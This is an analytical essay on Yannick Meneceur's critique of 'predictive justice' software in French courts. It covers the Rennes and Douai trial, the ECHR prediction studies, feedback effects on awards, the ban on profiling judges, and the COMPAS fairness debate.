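# Yannick Meneceur's critique of "predictive justice" and algorithmic tools in courts

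## What "predictive justice" tools promise, and why Meneceur says they are oversold

"Predictive justice" (in French, *justice prédictive*) is the commercial name for software that uses past court decisions to estimate how a lawsuit is likely to end or how much money a court will award. French companies began selling such software around 2016, mostly to law firms, insurers and corporate legal departments. Yannick Meneceur, a French judge, has criticised the idea in print since February 2018. He argues first that the software uses fairly ordinary statistics, and that its sellers have let others hope for much more.

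### Meneceur and his work on the subject

Meneceur came to the question from inside the court system. He signed *Le numérique, levier essentiel d’une meilleure efficacité et qualité de la justice* in September 2018 as a judge on secondment to the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), the Council of Europe body that compares how well member states' courts work. Justice ministries appoint the representatives who make up CEPEJ. A month later he signed as a policy adviser to the Council of Europe. The Université de Strasbourg now lists him as a part-time associate lecturer and an inspector of justice, with a thesis in progress on the regulation of AI.

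Meneceur first wrote about predictive justice in "Quel avenir pour la justice prédictive ?", which a French legal weekly published in February 2018. His main article on it, "Intelligence artificielle et mémoire de la justice : le grand malentendu", appeared in *Les Cahiers de la Justice* in July 2019, with Meneceur as principal author and Clementina Barbaro as co-author. An Italian version followed in 2020 and an English one, in *AI and Ethics*, in 2021. Cairn.info's author page for Meneceur lists Barbaro's affiliation as the CEPEJ, and a seminar programme from the Italian legal journal Questione Giustizia describes her as co-secretary of the Council of Europe's ad hoc committee on AI. Meneceur has since written a book on AI and its regulation (*L'intelligence artificielle en procès*, 2020), an article on a French government project called DataJust (2020) and a book on generative AI for lawyers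 (2024).

### The French market

The predictive justice business came from the United States. Lex Machina, a legal analytics project at Stanford University, became a company in 2010, and in 2014 researchers published a statistical model that correctly predicted about 70% of US Supreme Court decisions. Meneceur (2025) writes that such results opened the way to the enthusiasm for predictive justice. He makes this point in *La transformation numérique de la justice*, a study he directed with four year-groups of master's students at Strasbourg.

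In France, Predictice and Doctrine appeared around 2016 with case-law search engines that used machine learning, and Case Law Analytics followed in 2017 with a service for assessing the risk of a lawsuit. Companies like these, which sell software for legal work, are called legaltechs. Lawyers already had databases of judgments, but the legaltechs drew attention with a new promise that their software would give the range of sums a court might award in some civil and commercial disputes. Many of the entrepreneurs had little or no connection with the legal professions. Meneceur treats this as new because the state or the professions themselves had led the earlier waves of court computing.

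The companies needed court judgments in bulk. Articles 20 and 21 of the *Loi pour une République numérique* (2016) provide for the free release of court decisions to the public, with respect for the privacy of the people concerned, a policy known as open data of court decisions. But the first tools were on sale before this supply of data was in place. The government had still not issued the decree needed to apply the articles when Louis Larret-Chahine, a co-founder of Predictice, set out the case for the industry in *L'éthique de la justice prédictive* (2018). He warned that some data on the market came from uncontrolled collection. For example, if a company gathers its judgments from a single region, its statistics don't describe French courts in general, and its customers have no way of knowing this.

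Insurers have an obvious reason to pay for "predictive justice" tools. When deciding whether to settle a claim, they want to know what a court would probably award, and rough estimates across several hundred claims are useful even if many are wrong. But in 2018 Meneceur found few or no concrete uses of machine learning for analysing case law in European courts, though several countries seemed to have begun tests. In France, the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai had tried one such tool, Predictice, and the Rennes court was disappointed with it.

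### How a tool works

Meneceur's October 2018 article *Les systèmes judiciaires européens à l’épreuve du développement de l’intelligence artificielle* explains how "predictive justice" tools work, using divorce allowances as an example. The allowance (*prestation compensatoire*) is a sum that one spouse pays the other to make up for the gap in living standards that the divorce creates.

The company starts with a large number of past divorce judgments. A first program extracts the relevant facts from the text and turns them into data. For each case, it records the inputs (how long the marriage lasted, the spouses' jobs, ages and health, and the gap between their assets) and the result, which is the amount the judge awarded. A second program then looks for how each input may have influenced the result across all the cases, and builds a statistical model from what it finds.

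When a lawyer enters the facts of a new divorce, the model gives back two things. One is the probability that the court will grant an allowance at all. The other is a distribution of amounts, in other words several ranges with a likelihood attached to each. If *x* stands for the facts of the case, the model estimates P(award | *x*) and then, for the cases where there is an award, the distribution of the amount given *x*. For a couple divorcing after twenty years it might return a 75% chance of an award, most likely between €40,000 and €60,000. (These figures are invented.)

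A technician can also use the model to explore whether adultery affected the amount, although it was not on the list of criteria, or whether judges reacted to a claim that was far too high or too low. Meneceur finds this the interesting part of the exercise.

The model starts from facts that a lawyer has already put into legal categories, so a good part of the legal work is done before the software begins. The links it finds are correlations, which need not mean that one thing causes the other. Meneceur illustrates this with ice cream. A model can learn from past sales how many ice creams a town will buy at 25 degrees. But if one spot sells far more than the others, the reason may be the heat or a very good ice-cream maker, and a person has to work out which. People also have to choose the data and look for bias in it. Working out the cause is harder with judgments than with ice cream sales,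 because the correlations are between pieces of language.

### Expert systems and machine learning

Lawyers already knew one form of artificial intelligence, the expert system, in which people write the rules by hand. For divorce allowances, a programmer working with a family lawyer might write a rule that proposes an allowance if the marriage lasted more than a certain number of years and one spouse owns much more than the other, along with a formula for calculating the amount. The program then applies the rules to each case. Anyone who doubts the answer can read the rule that produced it.

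A machine learning program receives cases along with their outcomes and derives a model that fits them, instead of following rules that people have written. This is induction, reasoning from observed cases to a general pattern. Meneceur recalls the philosopher Karl Popper's warning that a person who has seen only white swans will conclude that all swans are white. A model built on past judgments has the same weakness when a new case is unlike the earlier ones.

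Meneceur also insists that the revival of AI after 2010 owed nothing to a discovery in basic research. Bayesian inference, a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, dates from the eighteenth century, and the first mathematical model of a neuron from 1943. The revival came from learning algorithms performing better, above all at recognising images and sounds. He stresses this history because good results on photographs are weak evidence that the same methods will do well on court judgments, and a buyer who has heard only of a "revolution" is unlikely to ask whether they do.

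### Prediction and forecast

Part of the dispute is about the name "predictive justice". To predict, in the strong sense, is to announce what will happen, whereas to forecast is to estimate what may happen from observations, normally with a margin of error. A 75% chance of an allowance is a forecast. It means that about three in four past cases with similar facts ended in an award, and the couple in question may well get a different result. The name "predictive justice" suggests that the software can tell what this judge will decide in this case.

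French distinguishes *prédictive* (predictive) from *prévisionnelle* (forecasting), and some researchers have switched to the second term. The report on the market for these tools by Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, uses *justice prévisionnelle* in its subtitle. Aurore Hyde is a professor of private law and Agnès Delaborde is a computer scientist. Meneceur keeps the usual name but puts "predictive" in quotation marks, and the subtitle of his February 2018 article refers to algorithms for "anticipating" decisions.

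Statisticians routinely use "predict" for what a model does with new data, and they don't take it as a claim to foresee the future. The word is fair among statisticians, but it is harder to defend in a product aimed at lawyers and noticed by ministers, who have no reason to know the technical sense.

### The charge of overselling

Meneceur writes that "predictive", "quantified" and "actuarial" justice are all sellers' names for one activity, calculating probabilities for legal professionals, legal departments and insurers. He calls this aim very modest ("*fort modeste*") and says it would deserve no criticism if it did not feed the fantasies of many public decision-makers. He accuses some of the entrepreneurs of "solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that technology can solve every social problem. He says they offer machine learning as a cure for all the courts' problems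 and ignore what the social sciences have learned about measuring human behaviour.

His 2025 study also describes how the hopes spread. The legaltechs met a real need among private buyers, though sometimes on shaky foundations, and they told an appealing story about modernity. Public officials, whose own computing projects kept running late, heard the story and began to talk of bringing the same tools into the courts. Courts would use them for a different purpose than the private buyers. An insurer can rely on a forecast that is right on average, because the errors largely cancel out over many files. A judge has to decide what is owed in one couple's case, and an average over other couples does not settle that.

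Meneceur's 2018 article charges in general terms that the tools were oversold, without quoting a company's advertising or naming an official. CNRS Le Journal's *La justice à l’heure des algorithmes et du big data*, from the magazine of the French national research centre, also described a run of sensational announcements about law and technology, many of them about work that was still exploratory or close to fantasy. In *Dix problèmes épistémologiques sur la justice prédictive* (2021), Rouvière, a law professor who drew on his experience with the design of an AI search engine for law, wrote of an unprecedented fashion in the scholarly literature and of enthusiasm in the business world. Some judges were hopeful too. Meneceur cites a February 2018 speech on predictive justice by Bertrand Louvel, then first president of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases,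 as an example of judges who saw in the tools a wider form of collegiality, the practice of deciding together with colleagues.

DataJust is the best documented case in which officials' hopes for such a tool failed. A decree of March 2020 gave the justice ministry two years to try using machine learning to produce compensation scales for bodily injury. The ministry gave up in January 2022. According to the 2025 study, the team had to establish whether 40 criteria were relevant, preventing bias required large resources, and the database held only appeal decisions. Critics also objected to the use of personal data and the lack of consultation with the legal professions. The failure supports Meneceur's claim that officials expected more of the technique than it could deliver in the time. It gives weaker support to the claim that marketing misled them, since the ministry ran the project itself.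 It also does not prove that a better-funded team with complete data would fail.

### The vendors' answer

Larret-Chahine's essay appeared in the same September 2018 issue of the journal *Enjeux numériques* as Meneceur's article on court computing, and much of it reads like agreement with Meneceur. He calls the idea of robot judges totally unrealistic, because too many factors go into a judgment, and he denies that the industry has any hidden plan to automate justice. He says the aim is to help legal professionals work better and to make the courts more transparent. He admits that full reliability is hard to imagine even in theory, because legal language changes, sentences can be ambiguous, and the software can fail on the double negatives in French judgments. The data will also never capture the heat in the courtroom, a judge's tiredness or a brilliant speech by counsel. Predictice's ethics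 committee had also decided to keep the tool out of criminal law.

He also makes a positive case, which Meneceur's first argument does not really address. People who know roughly what a court would award can settle sooner, which saves them years of waiting and a good deal of money. In high-volume litigation, he points out, scales of amounts were already widely used before any software existed. If that is what the product does, it is useful and the claim for it is limited.

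But Larret-Chahine's essay goes on to call predictive justice a revolution. Combined with open data, he writes, it is changing the concept of case law, because lawyers will be able to study millions of lower-court decisions and will no longer depend on the few disputes that reach the highest courts. He expects a new "isometric" legal system in which the authority of the high courts gradually gives way to statistics and each of France's nine thousand judges helps make the norm. He is predicting a new legal order from a program that does a modest calculation and, by his own account, can fail on a double negative, which is close to what Meneceur was complaining about.

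Larret-Chahine gives no figure for how often the tools are right, which is what would settle the matter for a buyer. A month later, in October 2018, Meneceur asked that the quality and error rate of the forecasts be measurable and disclosed. Larret-Chahine proposes instead that an independent authority, perhaps the French data protection regulator, should have access to the companies' source code, which would stay secret from competitors. An inspector could find faults in the program that way, but someone would have to compare the forecasts with the judgments that followed to learn whether an allowance forecast at €40,000 to €60,000 usually falls within that range.

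## Whether correlations between words can stand in for legal reasoning

Meneceur also objects that the software finds links between words and results, which is not how judges reach decisions. This objection would hold even if a tool's forecasts usually came true. He made the argument in a February 2018 article, and that October he referred readers back to it for the reasons why links between words can neither model a judge's decision nor explain a judge's behaviour.

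### The argument

Rouvière's *Le raisonnement par algorithmes* (2018) summarises the February article before replying to it. According to this summary, Meneceur argues that the software links sequences of words and produces statistical probabilities, which does not reproduce human reasoning. He adds that statistics depend on their context and can show spurious correlations, and that judging is a matter of interpretation, in which a judge validates a solution rather than deducing it.

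A fuller version of the argument appeared that December in a study appended to CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018). Xavier Ronsin and Vasileios Lampos wrote it. Ronsin headed the Rennes court of appeal, which had tried one of the French tools, and Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London, had co-written the best-known academic study in the field.

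Ronsin and Lampos compare software for court decisions to an online translator, which looks for the most likely match between groups of words and existing translations without understanding the sentence. The software matches groups of words to results in the same way. They write that its output therefore does not show whether a solution is lawful, and that the software cannot distinguish a legal argument from an illegal one.

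Some of the matches will be accidental. Ronsin and Lampos cite the mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo, who warn of a "deluge" of false correlations in large databases. Calude and Longo's argument draws on Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that any large enough collection must contain. Among any six people, for example, three will always all know each other or all be strangers. This is true of any six people, so finding such a group is not evidence of anything particular about them. Calude and Longo add that it seems impossible for an algorithm to tell such patterns from those that reflect a cause.

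A simpler version of the problem occurs in ordinary statistics. Suppose a company checks 1,000 words that are unrelated to divorce allowances, using a test with a 5% false positive rate. About 50 of the words will appear to be related.

Ronsin and Lampos themselves caution against generalising the mathematicians' argument too quickly. As a standard precaution, the company can set aside some judgments, build the model without them and then check whether the links hold in those judgments. Most accidental links will fail this check. A link that is real but not causal, such as the one involving the good ice-cream maker in Meneceur's example, will pass it and keep working until the circumstances change.

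The argument about interpretation rests on legal theory. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote of the "open texture" of law, meaning that the words of a rule leave some cases undecided. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles. Ronsin and Lampos add the French jurist Xavier Linant de Bellefonds's point that two coherent arguments can lead to different judgments because they start from different priorities.

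A written judgment tends to hide these choices. It usually takes the form of a syllogism, which states a rule, then the facts, then the result that follows. But the judge had to decide which facts were relevant, whether they were proven, which rule applied and what it meant. Ronsin and Lampos call the syllogism a way of presenting legal reasoning. The judge puts it together afterwards, partly to be convinced that the solution is sound, and it leaves out much of what led to the decision.

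Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, trace this view to the "new rhetoric" school associated with the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, which treats the reasons in a judgment as a justification meant to persuade. The formalist school instead sees judging as the logical application of law to a case. If Perelman's school is right, the software has a serious limitation, because it learns from published judgments, which contain the justification but not the deliberation.

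A program could therefore match past results very well without reproducing or explaining how judges reached them. That conclusion seems right, and it would hold even if none of the correlations were accidental.

### The Strasbourg study

The study Lampos had co-written was *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, by Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016). They took 584 judgments on torture, fair trial and private life, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, and removed the verdict from each text. A program broke the rest into sequences of one to four words and grouped related words into topics. It then gave each feature a weight, positive if the feature tended to go with a violation and negative if it tended to go with the opposite. To classify a judgment, the program computed

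score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

where each *x* measures how often a feature occurs, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. A positive score meant "violation". The program was right in 79% of cases on average, against 50% for a coin toss.

Commentators drew opposite lessons from this. Barraud (2017), in *Un algorithme capable de prédire les décisions des juges*, took the result as support for the view that judges work by syllogism. Aletras and colleagues noticed that the court's account of the facts predicted the outcome better than its legal discussion did, and cautiously suggested that this fits the "realist" view that judges respond to facts more than to legal rules. According to Ronsin and Lampos, the list of weighted words shows a mechanism "in no way comparable with legal reasoning". Formalists and their opponents have thus both drawn support from the same 79% figure, as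 one would expect if matching results reveals little about how judges think.

A more damaging problem is that the program's input was text the court had written once the case was over. Choosing and describing the relevant facts is part of deciding, so a court that has found a violation is likely to describe the facts in a way that supports that finding. Traces of the decision therefore remain in the text even after the verdict is removed. An applicant who wants to know the chances of success has only a raw account of what happened, and the study did not test the program on anything like that.

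The 584 cases also had little in common with ordinary applications. Ronsin and Lampos point out that in 2017 the court declared 70,356 applications inadmissible or struck them out. Suppose that one application in ten (an invented figure) ends in a violation, and that the program is right 79% of the time whether or not there is a violation. Out of 1,000 applications, it would correctly flag 79 of the 100 violations but wrongly flag 189 of the other 900, so fewer than a third of its "violation" forecasts would be correct.

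French officials accepted the figure more or less without question. In an answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the justice ministry said that the London researchers had not got their error rate below 20%, which it considered too high for a tool that helps with decisions. The ministry called the study HART, which is the name of an English police force's risk-assessment tool. Its caution was sensible, but the 20% was not the error rate for undecided cases, which nobody had measured.

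### The trial at Rennes and Douai

In the other test, judges used a commercial product. In late 2016 a company won a public prize for a tool that calculated the compensation a court would award. The justice ministry then arranged for the Rennes and Douai courts of appeal to try the software, Predictice, for about three months in spring 2017. The ministry supplied the decisions of all French appeal courts, which judges could already consult in an internal database. The software analysed the sums awarded and showed how they varied by region. Its stated purpose was to reduce excessive differences between courts.

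Licoppe and Dumoulin studied the trial at one of the two courts, giving the company a pseudonym. They interviewed its project leader twice and spoke to four of the judges, about half of those who took part. The trial covered only civil cases. The judges had volunteered, and each worked alone. Some ran test searches, and one looked up points for pending cases. Many saw only a degraded version of the interface because the court's computers were old.

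All four tried the software occasionally and lost interest. They found that it returned too many irrelevant results and gave them too little freedom to enter their own search criteria. They also already had other tools. One court division used a spreadsheet that calculated compensation for unfair dismissal from the employee's age and length of service, and judges across the country shared a reference table for bodily injury.

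The ministry gave its official verdict in December 2017, in a reply to a senator published in the Sénat's *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive* (2022). It called the approach modern but said the software needed marked improvement and, as it stood, added nothing for judges, who already had very good tools for analysing case law. In its later answer to the Assemblée nationale, the ministry added that lawyers, like judges, found that the software did not meet their needs. The lawyers' opinion matters more commercially because they were the customers.

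Ronsin and Lampos report that the software not only lacked added value but also gave "aberrant or inappropriate results", because it confused words that merely appeared in a judge's reasoning with the causes that had decided the case. This could happen when a divorce judgment mentions adultery only to say that it has no effect on the allowance. A program that counts words would group that judgment with those in which adultery mattered.

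This is the best direct evidence for Meneceur's premise about words, because it describes the predicted fault in a real product, but it is limited. Ronsin was reporting on his own court's trial, and neither he nor Lampos gives a count of the errors. No one seems to have asked the software for forecasts in pending cases and checked them against the judgments, so the trial could not show how well it forecast. The trial also tested an early version on users who needed it less than an insurer would.

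The company's side is harder to reconstruct. *Les juges et la justice prédictive* (2022), which appears to come from Predictice, describes mixed opinions at the end of the trial and some reluctance among judges. One judge did greet the project leader by remarking that the nightmare had arrived. But three of the four judges whom Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed said they had come out of curiosity or personal interest, so reluctance can't be the whole explanation. Larret-Chahine's essay of September 2018 does not mention the trial, but it says that such tools generally use published components like Google's SyntaxNet, which analyses the grammar of a sentence. The better products were therefore trying to do more than count words, though he admitted that they still made mistakes.

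### Rouvière's reply

Rouvière agrees with most of Meneceur's premises but asks why anyone would attack legal science fiction when lawyers have long known that no one can program legal reasoning. Expert systems failed to do so decades ago because people do not reason by following rules. Leibniz, who trained as a lawyer, imagined a fully calculable law in 1666 but gave the project up. An algorithm is another way of thinking about law, not an imitation of legal reasoning, and Rouvière sees no harm in that so long as lawyers go on arguing.

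Rouvière then distinguishes predictive justice, the project of anticipating what courts will decide, from statistics, which are only one way to go about it. A program that picked out the relevant decisions from a database would help a lawyer anticipate the result without dictating one. He compares such a program to the medical scanner, which deepened the art of diagnosis and did not abolish it. He says no one can predict the outcome of a trial, but one can anticipate it rationally, and legal scholars have always organised case law for that purpose.

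Part of this argument doesn't address machine learning, which was Meneceur's subject. Rouvière describes algorithms as series of "if… then" instructions and relies on the failure of expert systems. Critics also weren't the only people to imagine robot judges. The senator who asked about the Rennes and Douai trial noted that some people had read the Strasbourg study as a sign that robots might one day replace judges or lawyers.

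But I think Rouvière's main point still holds. If the product only has to help someone anticipate a result, the fact that it doesn't think like a judge is not a serious objection.

### Forecasting without reasoning

The critics often go from saying that the tool does not reason to saying that it does not forecast well, but these are different claims. A falling barometer helped sailors predict storms, even though it does not cause them or understand the weather.

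In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004) compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of legal experts for the same cases in the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. All the forecasts were made before the decisions. The model used six simple features of each case, such as the lower court it came from and the kind of party bringing it. It predicted 75% of the results correctly, compared with 59% for the experts, although nothing in it resembled legal reasoning. Results from one term of a very unusual court can't be generalized to French family judges, but they do show that a model can forecast court decisions without legal reasoning.

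Whether the European tools forecast well is an empirical question, and later research gives Meneceur more support on it. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, repeated the Strasbourg exercise on nine articles of the convention and got an average accuracy of 75%. When they trained the program on older cases and tested it on newer ones, which is closer to what a lawyer needs, the average fell to between 58% and 68%. They also got 65% using only the judges' surnames, a correlation that helps to classify cases but that no court could give as a reason for its decision.

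Even the tests on newer cases used text from finished judgments. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) argue in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that this is normal in the field. They surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% really predicted court decisions. A program that sorts finished judgments by outcome may help organise a database, but its score doesn't measure how well it would predict decisions that haven't been made yet.

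A more radical objection is that there is nothing to forecast. A research summary published by IERDJ (2022), the French institute for research on law and justice, calls the idea of guessing a judge's decision in a given case empty of meaning and dangerous. Its authors prefer to model the range of judgments that a case might receive. This seems to me a good reason to stop announcing single results, and a poor reason to stop checking. Statisticians can score each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for an award, 0 for none) and average the gaps:

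Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a tool that predicts 50% every time scores 0.25. This measure applies as easily to a seller who offers a range of outcomes as to one who offers a single answer.

### What language models change

Meneceur wrote this before language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, could read a case file and draft arguments for both sides. The premise that the software only links groups of words has held up worst. A current model can usually tell a judgment that relies on adultery from one that mentions it and sets it aside, and it can apply a stated rule to stated facts. It still learned to do so from statistical patterns in text, but describing it as only matching words no longer helps us much in predicting its errors. Its ability to draft arguments also suits the more modest aim of *La formation des juristes à la justice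 prédictive* (Rouvière, 2021), which concludes that prediction, if it exists, means anticipating the possible arguments.

The point about open texture still holds. Where the law leaves two results open, a model can set out both and estimate which one a court will prefer, but someone still has to choose and take responsibility for the choice. The point about the syllogism now applies to models too. A model can write out tidy reasons for its forecast, but they may be no better a record of how it reached the forecast than a judge's reasons are of how the judge reached a decision.

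Better models do not solve the problem of using text written after the decision, and they may make it worse, since a more capable model will detect fainter hints of the outcome in the court's account of the facts. A language model's training data may also have included the judgment itself. The fair test is slow because it involves giving the model the parties' filings in pending cases, recording its probabilities, and waiting for the judgments.

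## How predictions could change judgments and weaken judicial independence

A forecast of a court award can affect the award if the judge sees it. Critics of predictive justice call this the performative effect, in which a prediction changes behaviour and later events come to match it. In the study appended to CEPEJ's charter, Ronsin and Lampos describe it as the risk that a system will gradually produce the same output because it influences the people who supply its data. Their example is the compensation scale, a table of usual or recommended amounts for a type of claim. Once judges follow a scale, their awards go into the next version, so the scale comes to reflect little besides its own earlier amounts.

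### How the loop works

A tool displays the average of past awards in similar cases. A judge who had another sum in mind moves towards that average. The company that runs the tool then adds the new judgment to its database, so the next judge sees an average that the tool has already influenced.

Suppose that, without the tool, judges would award an average of €10,000 for a certain injury, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of €3,000. The tool displays €10,000, and each judge moves halfway towards it. A judge who would have awarded €14,000 awards €12,000, and one who would have awarded €7,000 awards €8,500. The average stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to €1,500. The company can now truthfully advertise that its forecasts are typically off by half as much as before, although the software itself has not improved.

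The harm appears when the right amount changes. Suppose the cost of care goes up and the judges' own assessments now average €12,000. The tool still displays €10,000, so awards average €11,000. The tool then displays €11,000, and awards rise to €11,500 in the next round and €11,750 in the one after. If *w* is the weight that judges give to the displayed figure, then

average award = (1 − *w*) × judges' own average + *w* × displayed average

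and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of *w* each round. With *w* at 0.8, awards would still average just under €11,000 after three rounds. With *w* at 1 they would never move at all.

This assumes that the tool uses only the latest round of judgments. If it pools them with ten earlier rounds at €10,000, it will display about €10,091 after the first round, and second-round awards will average about €11,045 instead of €11,500. A large historical database, normally a selling point, makes the delay worse.

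### A statistical norm beside the law

In his October 2018 article, Meneceur describes how predictions might begin to change judgments, though he does not use the word "performative". He accuses some entrepreneurs of treating their tools' output as norms to follow, when it is an imperfect and slanted reflection of a reality that people should first describe and understand. He also warns that the tools may give too much weight to average behaviour, at the expense of real interpretation of the law.

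In an October 2020 essay with almost the same title as his 2019 article with Barbaro, Meneceur used the phrase "*norme issue du nombre*", a norm that comes from sheer numbers. Bordere (2026), in *Les algorithmes rêvent-ils d'un droit factualisé ?*, traces the phrase to a 2017 article by Buat-Ménard and Giambiasi, two judges working at the Cour de cassation. The worry about performative effects isn't unique to Meneceur either. Bordere studied 431 French texts on these tools, written up to June 2022, and found the worry in 71% of those by academics and 59% of those by practitioners. These figures show how widely French lawyers share the worry, but they aren't evidence that judges' awards have changed.

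Ronsin and Lampos ask whether such a norm would be a new source of law, and whether judges should have to explain why they depart from it. Article 12 of the French code of civil procedure requires judges to settle disputes by the applicable rules of law. A judge who also had to justify every departure from the majority trend would in practice apply a second set of rules, perhaps calculated by an unsupervised private company. Ronsin and Lampos suggest that this would come close to taking away the judge's function.

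They also point out that a majority trend does not reflect the hierarchy of courts. If the Cour de cassation changes how courts must assess a loss, lower courts ought to follow its ruling at once. But the ruling is one decision among thousands, so the average will keep reflecting the old method for years.

### Pressure on the judge

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. A judge who looks at an average of past decisions does not obviously breach that right, since judges have always read each other's decisions. The threat to independence is greater when judges face negative consequences for departing from the average.

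Ronsin and Lampos describe two ways predictions could weaken judicial independence. Where judges are not fully independent, the government could monitor those who depart from the norm. In criminal cases, a judge who decides against the software's prediction takes on more responsibility if things go wrong than one who follows it and can use it as an excuse. This matters most where judges face re-election or personal liability.

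Meneceur proposed safeguards against this in 2018. Judges should remain responsible for their decisions and should not be able to justify them solely by an automated proposal. No legal professional should be liable merely for departing from such a proposal. The parties should be able to challenge the system's logic before the judge. These rules would deal with formal sanctions, but they would do less to stop a busy judge from gradually moving towards the predicted figure without being told to.

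### Profiling individual judges

Judges face pressure as individuals when the data include their names. Judge profiling means using the published decisions of named judges to assess, compare or predict their behaviour. Ronsin and Lampos report that knowing the names of some presiding judges in French administrative courts made it possible to calculate how often appeals against orders to leave France failed before them. Some commentators took the results as proof that the judges were not impartial.

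Ronsin and Lampos reply with an example from family law. If a court usually decides that children should live with their mother, this may reflect a preference for women, but it may also reflect the parents' working hours and incomes, the local supply of childcare, or the fact that one parent did not ask for the child to live with them. Similarly, a court near a large detention centre hears different expulsion cases from a court that rarely deals with them. On a panel, the presiding judge may have voted against the decision that carries his or her name.

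This is a good answer to anyone who relies on raw rates, but it is weaker against a careful study. If a court assigns similar cases to its judges at random, differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a large and lasting gap between two judges' rates. The gap would still not reveal a motive, but a litigant would have good reason to care about it.

Article 33 of France's justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. The Conseil constitutionnel, the French constitutional court, accepted the ban because profiling could lead to pressure on judges and to litigants choosing their court. The concern about litigants choosing their court has some basis, since Ronsin and Lampos mention that plaintiffs in French press cases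 already looked for the courts that awarded the most.

There are serious objections to the ban. Its wording makes no exception for researchers studying whether judges treat foreigners and citizens alike. Lawyers will also keep comparing judges from experience, which favours firms that appear before the same court every week. Ronsin and Lampos worried that only rich firms could afford the software, and the ban does prevent that inequality. But it does little about the performative effect, because a tool can show an average without naming any judge.

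Other countries weigh the matter differently. The French judge Jean-Paul Jean noted in a May 2019 talk, published by AHJUCAF (2022), an association of supreme courts in French-speaking countries, that Americans have a broader idea of the right to information and that their judges are elected and sit alone. Responsibility for a decision is therefore already personal. Swiss judges are also elected, and Ronsin and Lampos describe the publication of their names as a guarantee of accountability to citizens.

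### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Meneceur cites COMPAS, software that American criminal courts already use, to show how a score can bring discrimination into a courtroom. Made by Northpointe (now Equivant), COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court, based on a 137-item questionnaire with no questions about race. Judges in some states see the scores when they decide on detention before trial or on a sentence. Unlike the French tools, which forecast judges' decisions, COMPAS forecasts defendants' behavior, so it is not an example of the loop in awards.

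In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for about 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time and that its errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, against 28% of Black defendants. Ronsin and Lampos at one point misreport this as a prediction that Black people were twice as likely to reoffend. The twofold difference was in how often defendants who did not reoffend had been wrongly rated as medium or high risk.

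Northpointe responded that a high score meant the same risk regardless of the defendant's race. ProPublica's own data roughly support this. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

Both sides could be right, because Northpointe measured what share of the people flagged reoffended, while ProPublica measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged. When two groups reoffend at different recorded rates, an imperfect tool generally can't equalise every measure between them at once.

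Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, and a tool that catches 60% of reoffenders in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A flag means a 60% risk in both groups, yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whose work Ronsin and Lampos cite, expressed the relation as

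FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where *p* is the share who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders missed. If *p* differs between the groups while PPV and FNR are equal, FPR has to differ.

Meneceur relies on the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi, who also concluded that the two findings were compatible and reflected different ideas of fairness. Gummadi adds that tuning a tool to catch more reoffenders also makes it wrongly flag more people. That trade-off exists even within a single group, so it doesn't by itself explain the racial gap. But it supports Meneceur's point that someone has to choose between kinds of error, and that the law and the courts should make that choice, not a private designer.

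The recorded rates may result from a feedback loop. Ronsin and Lampos warn that when software marks a neighbourhood as risky, more police go there and find more crime. If a risk score uses those records, residents will look more dangerous.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS score. Loomis challenged the use of the score, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, holding that the judge had kept full discretion. But it barred courts from making the score decisive and required a written warning about the score's limits. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

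The ruling relies on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score. The performative effect puts that freedom in doubt, since a judge can be legally free to disagree and still be influenced. But a score has little influence on sentences if judges ignore it, and Licoppe and Dumoulin cite research in American courts by the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found that judges did not use such software systematically, or did not necessarily use it when making their decisions.

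### Judges already use scales

Any threat that scales pose to judicial independence comes partly from judges, because French judges drew up their shared table for bodily injury themselves. Licoppe and Dumoulin trace the table to a judge who had worked at the judges' training school and set up a working group across several courts. One judge they interviewed said that he and his colleagues had not waited for software companies before trying to make their decisions consistent.

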